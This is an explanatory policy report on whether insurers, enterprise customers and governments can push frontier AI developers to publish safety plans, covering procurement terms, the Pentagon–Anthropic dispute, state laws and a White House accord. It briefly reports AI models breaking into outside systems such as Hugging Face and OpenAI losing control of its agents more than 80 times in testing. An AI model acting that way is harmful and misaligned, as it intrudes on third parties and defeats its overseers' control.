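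The reactor owners also police one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once took warnings that a utility's top executives had ignored to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to belong to the institute. If losses are bad enough, the insurer can charge each member ten times its annual premium, though according to AM Best, a credit rating agency, it has never had to.

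This is good evidence that insurers can inspect and price a dangerous technology without many accidents to learn from, but much weaker evidence that they can get safety plans published. The institute usually keeps its safety scores private, and the insurers send their inspection reports to the plant owners. The system also relies on a regulator that licenses every reactor, and frontier AI has no such regulator.

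According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025 for its $500 million of cover. That premium was 0.22 per cent of the limit, and the rate Trout estimates for AI catastrophes is at least 27 times as high.

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst possible accident. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Price-Anderson would cap liability for a similar accident involving three American reactors at $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. European countries that use the Paris Convention also rely on public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes at least €700 million of private insurance, followed by at least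 €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states jointly.

### Proposals to make cover compulsory

Several scholars want to apply a version of this to AI. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed making developers alone strictly liable, up to a cap, for catastrophes their models cause, and legally requiring them to insure against that liability. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would add an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the largest. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require insurance for both training and deploying advanced AI, and acknowledges that this would take legislation (Weil, 2024, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*). In a February 2026 talk at Harvard Law School, he proposed that the required coverage increase with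 a model's dangerous capabilities.

Trout's later article shows that the effect of requiring insurance depends on how the law is written. If the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, he thinks insurers would compete on price, wait to see what claims came in and exclude catastrophes where they could. He also thinks the biggest developers would use their captives (insurers they own). He prefers a law that applies only to the few leading developers and only to named catastrophes, with at least $2 billion of cover and no captives. Because ordinary insurers would probably not offer that much, he would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't form one.

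*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) returns to the idea of a mutual, which would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to bring about a mutual, which is to make rival developers jointly responsible for damage that one of them can't pay for, so that each has a reason to watch the others. Members would certainly want to see their competitors' safety plans, but it is less clear that they would want those plans made public, since their own would have to be published too.

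All of these remain proposals. As of December 2026, no known law requires frontier developers to carry catastrophe insurance. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, a House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has presented a framework for catastrophic AI risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay. Greater liability would give developers more reason to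 buy insurance even if it were not required.

### Three objections in principle

Insurers prefer losses that are accidental, measurable and limited in size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces the usual tests of insurability to a list Berliner published in 1982, and frontier AI does badly on several of them.

AI has almost no loss history, and the little it has soon goes out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve much weaker systems. They argue that insurers can test the current system instead of waiting for claims. The record of nuclear insurance partly supports them. Trout also finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they have recognized them, but fail badly with those they never considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.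 The US Treasury now describes a terrorism scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. AI Frontiers presents this exercise as a model for AI.

The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. They expect premiums to depend on cruder facts, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. If they are right, publishing a safety plan would not lower a developer's premium. Trout replies that insurers can still require good practice as a condition of cover. That is a fair answer, and it suggests that anyone who wants insurers to press for safety plans should ask them to require the plans rather than offer discounts for them.

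Correlated losses are a harder problem. Insurance works because most customers don't have a disaster in the same year. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Even they advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an underlying model for now. For catastrophes they suggest a mutual insurer, government support and catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose investors their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers towards tougher safety standards. Investors in a public bond would need written information before buying, so this may be the form of insurance most likely to get a safety plan published.

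The last objection is that the worst damage would exceed the assets of any company or insurer. A developer has little financial reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns, and no one could collect on a policy after human extinction. Weil proposes punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish and deter. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would add damages for the risk the developer had taken. Weil would allow this only where the best precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. He admits that companies might otherwise prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the catastrophe.

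Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that punitive damages of this kind might be unconstitutional, that courts would be guessing at the risk, and that a developer might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety work. He would make the government the insurer of last resort. Before each large training run, a developer would pay a fee based on the chance of disaster estimated in a regular survey of experts and developers. To encourage honest answers, the survey would pay more for an answer that was more common than respondents had predicted. If they expected 10 per cent of the group to put the risk above 1 in 1,000 and 25 per cent did, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. The government could exclude a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. It would spend the fees on safety research.

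This scheme would charge developers, before any disaster, for risks that no private policy could cover. But Trout says one advantage is that developers could reveal how dangerous they think their work is without giving away sensitive information. They would therefore not need to publish a safety plan.

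## The case for enterprise customers, and what they ask for in practice

Insurers can press a frontier developer only if it wants cover. Enterprise customers have more leverage because developers already depend on their money. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the first half of the year, usage fees from businesses brought in about $13.1 billion, roughly 80 per cent of its revenue, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

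Many of those customers' contracts let them reduce or stop their usage with little or no notice. Anthropic can't cut its costs as quickly, because it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and owes much of that however little its customers use. It therefore has good reason to hand over a document that a large customer asks for.

Leaving a developer is harder in practice than in theory, because a business that has built its software and routines around one model has to rebuild them around another. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) presents dependence on a single vendor as the lesson for buyers. Kahn reports that Anthropic is also trying to move customers into multi-year deals that they can't cancel, which offer cheaper usage in exchange for a minimum spend. A customer that signs such a deal gives up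 most of its power to leave, so it should make its requests before it signs.

### The SOC 2 precedent

Business customers have already made one safety document, the SOC 2 audit report, a normal condition of sale. An outside accountant examines the supplier's security and, if the supplier chooses, its availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. American law doesn't generally require software companies to get a report, but they do because corporate security teams are reluctant to buy without one, and because they can give the same report to hundreds of customers instead of answering each one's questions separately.

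The same could happen with safety plans. If enough customers asked a developer how it would control a far more capable system, the developer might find it easier to publish one answer than to write hundreds.

SOC 2 reports are an imperfect precedent for published safety plans, for two reasons. First, a SOC 2 report helps a buyer protect its own data, so each buyer has a selfish reason to insist on one, whereas a safety plan benefits everyone, including businesses that never asked for it. Second, customers mostly did not need suppliers to publish the reports. Suppliers usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential, although a shorter public version, SOC 3, exists for marketing.

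### How much buying power customers have

A customer that spends $50 million a year provides 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that takes in $50 billion, and 50 such customers provide 5 per cent. Anthropic's revenue is now higher than that. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts it at $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The company's own "run rate" was about $81 billion at the end of October. The company calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so one busy month raises it a great deal.

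| | Third-quarter revenue, annualized | October run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $67.8 billion | $81 billion |
| One customer spending $50 million | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| Fifty such customers | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Customers needed to reach 5% | 68 | 81 |

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that only about 250 customers pay Anthropic $10 million or more a year. A group of 68 customers that each spent $50 million would therefore make up more than a quarter of those customers, and all 68 would have to agree on what they wanted.

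Losing 5 per cent of its revenue would have cost Anthropic about $850 million in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. Since much of its computing bill is fixed, most of the lost revenue would have added to that loss. But Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October alone, and at that pace it would replace the revenue from 68 departing customers in under two weeks. Customers will have more influence when growth slows, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will, possibly sharply.

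Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers. Its five largest supplied about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5 per cent each on average. One of them could put as much revenue at risk as 68 customers spending $50 million each. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two customers supplied 12 per cent each, and McEachran notes that the prospectus does not name them. Anyone organizing buyers to ask for a safety plan should start with the five largest, but would first have to identify them.

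Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models. Fried points out that these companies are also Anthropic's investors, computing suppliers and competitors. They are well placed to demand a safety plan, but they profit when Anthropic grows, and if they did demand one, at least two of them would have to explain why their own AI divisions had not published one. A business that buys through them has less direct contact with the developer.

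Most buyers also spend too little on AI for it to get much attention from the executives who could decide to make an issue of superintelligence. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter they spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it.

### Procurement, step by step

A buyer's checks on a supplier, known as procurement due diligence, start with a questionnaire, often as part of a request for proposals. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, advises buyers to ask how a supplier trained and governs its model, and to treat an unclear answer as a warning sign. It also warns that a requirement left out of the request is unlikely to appear later. A buyer that wants a safety plan should therefore ask at this stage whether the developer has published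 one, where it is, and when the developer last revised it.

Next the buyer asks for evidence, usually a SOC 2 report, certificates and technical documents. ISACA advises buyers to also ask for a list of the data, models and algorithms in the product, and to test the system on their own examples and try to make it fail. A safety plan is harder to check. The buyer can confirm that it exists and compare it with the developer's system cards, but can't test how the developer would handle a system that nobody has built.

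The supplier then makes promises, known as warranties, in the contract. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's guidance for company boards, recommends limits on the supplier's use of customer data for training, clear ownership of what the system produces, and compensation if the output infringes someone's copyright or privacy. These promises need to be measurable. ISACA rejects "the system should be fair" as too vague for a contract, and a developer's promise to take safety seriously would be too vague for the same reason.

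The contract should also specify how soon the supplier must report an incident and what happens if it reports late. Buyers normally count only incidents that affect their own data. A customer worried about catastrophic risk would ask for more, such as prompt notice when a model escapes a test environment, even if the escape never affected the customer's systems.

Finally, enterprise customers ask for audit and exit rights. An audit right lets the buyer check the supplier's claims during the contract. An exit right lets the buyer leave, ideally with its data and enough help to move to another supplier. ISACA also suggests "reopener" clauses, which allow the buyer to renegotiate if the risks or the law change. These rights give the earlier promises force, because a customer that can't leave has little leverage over its supplier.

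### A model contract term

A term requiring a safety plan could read like this in plain words:

1. The supplier keeps a safety plan on a public website for as long as the contract runs. The plan covers all the AI systems it trains, including unreleased ones, up to and including superintelligence.
2. The plan explains how the supplier will detect and contain a system that pursues the wrong goals, what would make the supplier halt development, who makes that decision, and which outsiders can check.
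3. The supplier reviews the plan at least once a year and before each release of a more capable model. It keeps old versions online.
4. The supplier gives the customer 30 days' written notice before it weakens any commitment. In an emergency it may give notice up to five working days afterwards, with its reasons.
5. Once a year, a senior executive confirms in writing that the supplier has followed the plan, or lists where it has not.
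6. If the supplier breaks this term and does not put matters right within 60 days, the customer may end the contract and owes none of the remaining minimum spend.

The supplier would breach the term if it had no plan online, left out a required subject, missed a review, weakened a commitment without notice or signed a false confirmation. It could change its plan with proper notice, and withhold details that would help an attacker if it said what kind of detail it had withheld. It could also admit that it does not yet know how to align a superintelligence, because punishing that admission would encourage developers to hide what they don't know.

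The remedy is the right to end the contract, because a customer could hardly prove that a missing plan had cost it money. Limiting the remedy to this also makes the term easier for a developer to accept, though another party's lawyer could still quote the plan in court. For a customer that pays by usage and can already leave, the exit right adds nothing, and only the notice and the yearly confirmation are useful.

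Procurement staff could check that the plan covers every required subject, but most couldn't judge whether it would work, so a developer could meet the contract term with a weak plan. Publishing a weak plan would still be an improvement, because critics can't point out its flaws until they have read it.

Customers may struggle to get a developer to agree to the term. The law firm Lewis Silkin warns in a May 2026 chapter on AI procurement that large providers of language models rarely negotiate. Smaller suppliers negotiate more often, but they usually don't train the most capable models. The term is therefore realistic for a developer's biggest customers, governments, and perhaps a group of businesses that adopt the same wording.

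### What buyers ask for now

Four published guides give a fair idea of what buyers are advised to ask. *Procure with purpose*, which New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation wrote for regulators that buy AI tools, lists five things to confirm with a vendor and nine subjects for the contract. The other three guides come from Cleary Gottlieb, Lewis Silkin and ISACA. The table sorts the items in the four guides' main lists by whom or what they protect.

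| Guidance | Items | Buyer's data, security or legal exposure | Performance, price or continuity | Developer's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, vendor checks | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, contract clauses | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cleary Gottlieb, contract protections | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lewis Silkin, due diligence topics | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
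| ISACA, contract terms | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |

Some items could go in either of the first two columns. An audit right, for instance, can cover both security and performance. The last column would be zero either way, but that result depends on the kind of document, because these guides are for buyers of any AI tool, from a chatbot to software that screens job applicants. A large bank negotiating directly with OpenAI may well ask for more.

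Cleary Gottlieb tells boards to obtain model cards, which are similar to system cards, and warns that AI agents can now carry out complex cyberattacks on their own. But it discusses these attacks as a danger to the customer's systems, and does not suggest asking what the developer would do if it lost control of a model.

Legal liability explains much of what buyers ask. A business is responsible for what its AI tools do, even when someone else built them. Cleary Gottlieb cites the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that allegedly failed to oversee a supplier's AI system, and notes that shareholders may sue directors over losses caused by AI. A buyer is unlikely to be sued over its supplier's lack of a plan for superintelligence, so its lawyers have little reason to ask about one. If a court or regulator held a customer partly responsible for choosing a reckless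 developer, the questionnaires would probably change within months.

Buyers have one selfish reason to want a safety plan that the guides overlook. They would learn from it when the developer might halt development or withdraw a model. A company that runs its customer service on that model needs to know this because a withdrawal could interrupt its service, as a power cut could. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation already tells agencies to plan for a vendor's exit and for steep price rises, and those plans should also cover a safety pause.

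In April 2025 Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He told them to put security ahead of rushing out new features and warned that heavy reliance on a few software providers created risks for the whole economy. The letter shows that a powerful customer can publicly press its suppliers about danger to others as well as to itself, as a demand for a safety plan would require. But Opet was writing about cybersecurity and did not ask AI developers for a plan for superintelligence.

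Some buyers also look for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for managing AI. ISACA names the standard as one of the frameworks behind its advice. To be certified, an organization must show an auditor that it has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for improving them. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

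The certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI risk in the part of its business it chose to have audited, but not that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop, and it does not require the developer to publish its risk assessments. A developer could hold the certificate without having a safety plan, and a busy procurement team might accept the certificate in place of one.

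### Does a better safety record win business?

If customers rewarded safety without asking for it, developers might publish plans to attract them. Anthropic has the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and its sales have grown. According to Ehsan, its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900.

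That is weak evidence that safety attracts customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are only one step apart on the index, which is hardly enough to explain such growth. Kahn attributes the growth to booming demand for AI that helps with coding, accounting and other tasks. Fried says the company's future depends on models good enough to justify premium prices as cheaper ones improve. A reputation for caution may have helped with banks and hospitals, but the revenue figures can't separate that effect from the quality of the product. Revenue could also improve safety, since a company with more money can hire more safety researchers.

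Even if reputation does win customers, Anthropic won them without a complete safety plan. Its sales give it no sign that buyers want one.

The break-in by OpenAI's models that came to light in July 2026 gave customers an obvious reason to ask developers harder questions. A business that switched suppliers afterwards would have had little reason to announce it, and even less to say that a missing safety plan was the cause. Customers who want developers to learn from such a decision have to tell them why they left.

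### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has done what few customers do and broken openly with a developer over safety terms. It wanted fewer restrictions.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). If the Pentagon had spent it all in one year, that would have been about 3.6 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue that summer. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

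Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights.

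The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic led employees of Google and OpenAI to take Anthropic's side in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

The government did far more than take its business elsewhere. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record behind them "slim". The Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports.

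Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish a company for refusing its terms.

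On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use an old version for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning on AI safety. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

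Supporters of the Pentagon have a reasonable point about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders need to know that the systems they rely on will work. That would justify buying from another supplier, but it is a poor reason to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

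On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The remaining designation stands until a court decides otherwise.

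By the attribution tests, the Pentagon's demand had no visible effect on the two limits. Anthropic kept them even though, by its own account, the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. An ordinary customer has none of the Pentagon's legal powers and usually spends much less, so it should not expect to force a developer to give up something it considers a principle. But publishing a safety plan is a smaller concession, and a company that already considers itself careful might agree to it with little resistance.

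The ruling may also make a developer more cautious about what it puts in a plan. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A good safety plan would say when the developer will halt work or withdraw a model, and a customer that fears interruptions might buy elsewhere because of it. The model contract term therefore also needs a sentence in which the customer agrees that a pause under the published plan is not a breach.

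## The case that only governments get plans published

The main alternative to the case for private pressure starts from legal powers like those the Pentagon used against Anthropic. On this view, developers publish safety documents when a state asks or orders them to, and employees, insurers and customers matter mostly because they help bring about or enforce laws.

A government can require every large developer to publish a plan at the same time, so no company is put at a disadvantage by publishing first. It can also fine a company that refuses and demand information that nobody else can get.

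California's dealings with OpenAI show how far that last power reaches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No staff petition or procurement questionnaire is known to have produced a comparable figure. But Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted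 messages, so even a state with legal powers may struggle to get the details.

### From Seoul to New York

Sixteen leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the total later reached 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state when a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, suggests that the commitments' light wording came out of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit.

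The European Union went further, at least in its written rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but gives few details about how. Those details are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. Signatories write a full framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. They publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

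California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires a large developer to publish a framework covering its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, the security of its models, its internal governance and how it decides whether to use or release a model. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. If it redacts anything, it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can.

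New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, began as a tougher bill and ended up close to SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which, unlike the other two, requires an audit by an outside party.

These rules measure a model by the number of calculations a developer used to train it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American one.

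| | Who it covers | What must be public | What may stay private | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The 20 companies that signed | A safety framework | Details that would raise risk or give away too much commercial information | None | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with models above 10^25 calculations, or that the EU designates | A summary of the framework, where necessary | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 |
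| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million | A framework, and a report with each new model | Trade secrets; details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 |

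The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, and the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals about 40 minutes of that. The EU's maximum of three per cent would be $390 million. But the EU requires less publication than California does, so the largest fine in the table enforces one of the weakest duties to inform the public.

SB 53 is still a new law. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September 2026 a watchdog group was accusing OpenAI of breaking it. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that California is still deciding how to implement the law, and expects those choices to matter well beyond the state.

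### Who had a framework before and after

If governments get developers to publish frameworks, the number that have one should rise after each of these steps. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index are a convenient sample because the Institute recorded which of them had a framework by June of that year.

| Step | Companies with a framework before | Companies with a framework after | New publishers |
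|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 by the Paris summit | Meta; xAI, in draft |
| EU code, July 2025 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | None; xAI finished its draft |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | None |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety plans before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published only four days before and may have been preparing for the summit. If so, the summit's commitments deserve credit for three companies in this sample. Every increase in published plans came from an unenforceable promise rather than a binding law.

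Meta is the clearest case. It had released powerful models for years without a framework, promised one in Seoul, and published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in the same few days. The summit deadline explains why several companies finished at almost the same time. Meta may have wanted to catch up with its three rivals, but that wouldn't explain the shared timing. Meta still had a framework in 2026, so by the attribution tests the Seoul commitments changed the company's behaviour. A few months after Paris, it refused to sign the EU code, which suggests that it had published its framework to keep a specific promise, not because it had come to favour regulation in general.

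xAI did only part of what it had promised. On 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, it published a document marked as a draft and said a final version would follow within three months. The final version appeared in August, about three months late. By then outside critics had pointed out the missed date, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had just begun to apply, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code. Seoul contributed, but it is hard to say how much of the finished document it explains.

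Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) also signed in Seoul but still have no published framework. So of the four signatories in the sample that lacked a framework when they signed, two have published one. Mistral also signed the EU code, so it may have sent the AI Office a framework that the public can't see. The other two companies without a published framework, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign in Seoul.

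The state laws were never likely to add anyone to the list of companies with published plans, because lawmakers wrote them for the biggest American developers, which least needed to be told to publish. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the American computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and both companies already had frameworks. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used. But Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai probably earned less than $500 million in 2025, which would exempt them regardless of what they trained.

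The laws are still useful. A company that published its framework voluntarily could take it down the next day, but under SB 53 it can't. The law also affected what companies wrote. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, although it had already had its own for more than two years. The number of companies that publish is the easiest thing to measure, but it leaves out most of the benefits of a binding law.

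### Attempts to override the states

State laws can keep a framework online only while they remain in force, and federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws he considered onerous. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

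In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models for three years. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists a California law on training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content among the laws the draft would affect. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most.

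The draft federal law would replace much of what it removed from state law. Large developers would have to publish a framework much like California's, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that left its framework offline for 30 days could owe $30 million. Every six months, licensed outside auditors would check whether the developer was following the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate. People who want to read these documents could be better off under such a law than under the state laws it displaced.

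By September, senators were working on something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. As of early December 2026, no federal law is known to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The danger for publication is that a federal law could override these state laws without replacing them, which would leave American developers with only the voluntary promises they made in 2024 and whatever the EU requires.

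### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's name does not mean that it concerns machines far beyond human ability.

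Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
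3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

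The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

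Only the announcement about controls comes close to a public document. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes it as a process for introducing controls that keep models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". A company could satisfy that with a page of dates. The auditors' findings go to the board, and the published terms don't oblige anyone to release them. The accord therefore gives the public almost nothing to read, though it may well make some companies safer, since an auditor with real access can find problems that an outsider reading a framework would miss.

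It is also hard to credit the White House alone. The companies signed after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That level of public concern gave executives reasons to promise an audit even without a president's request.

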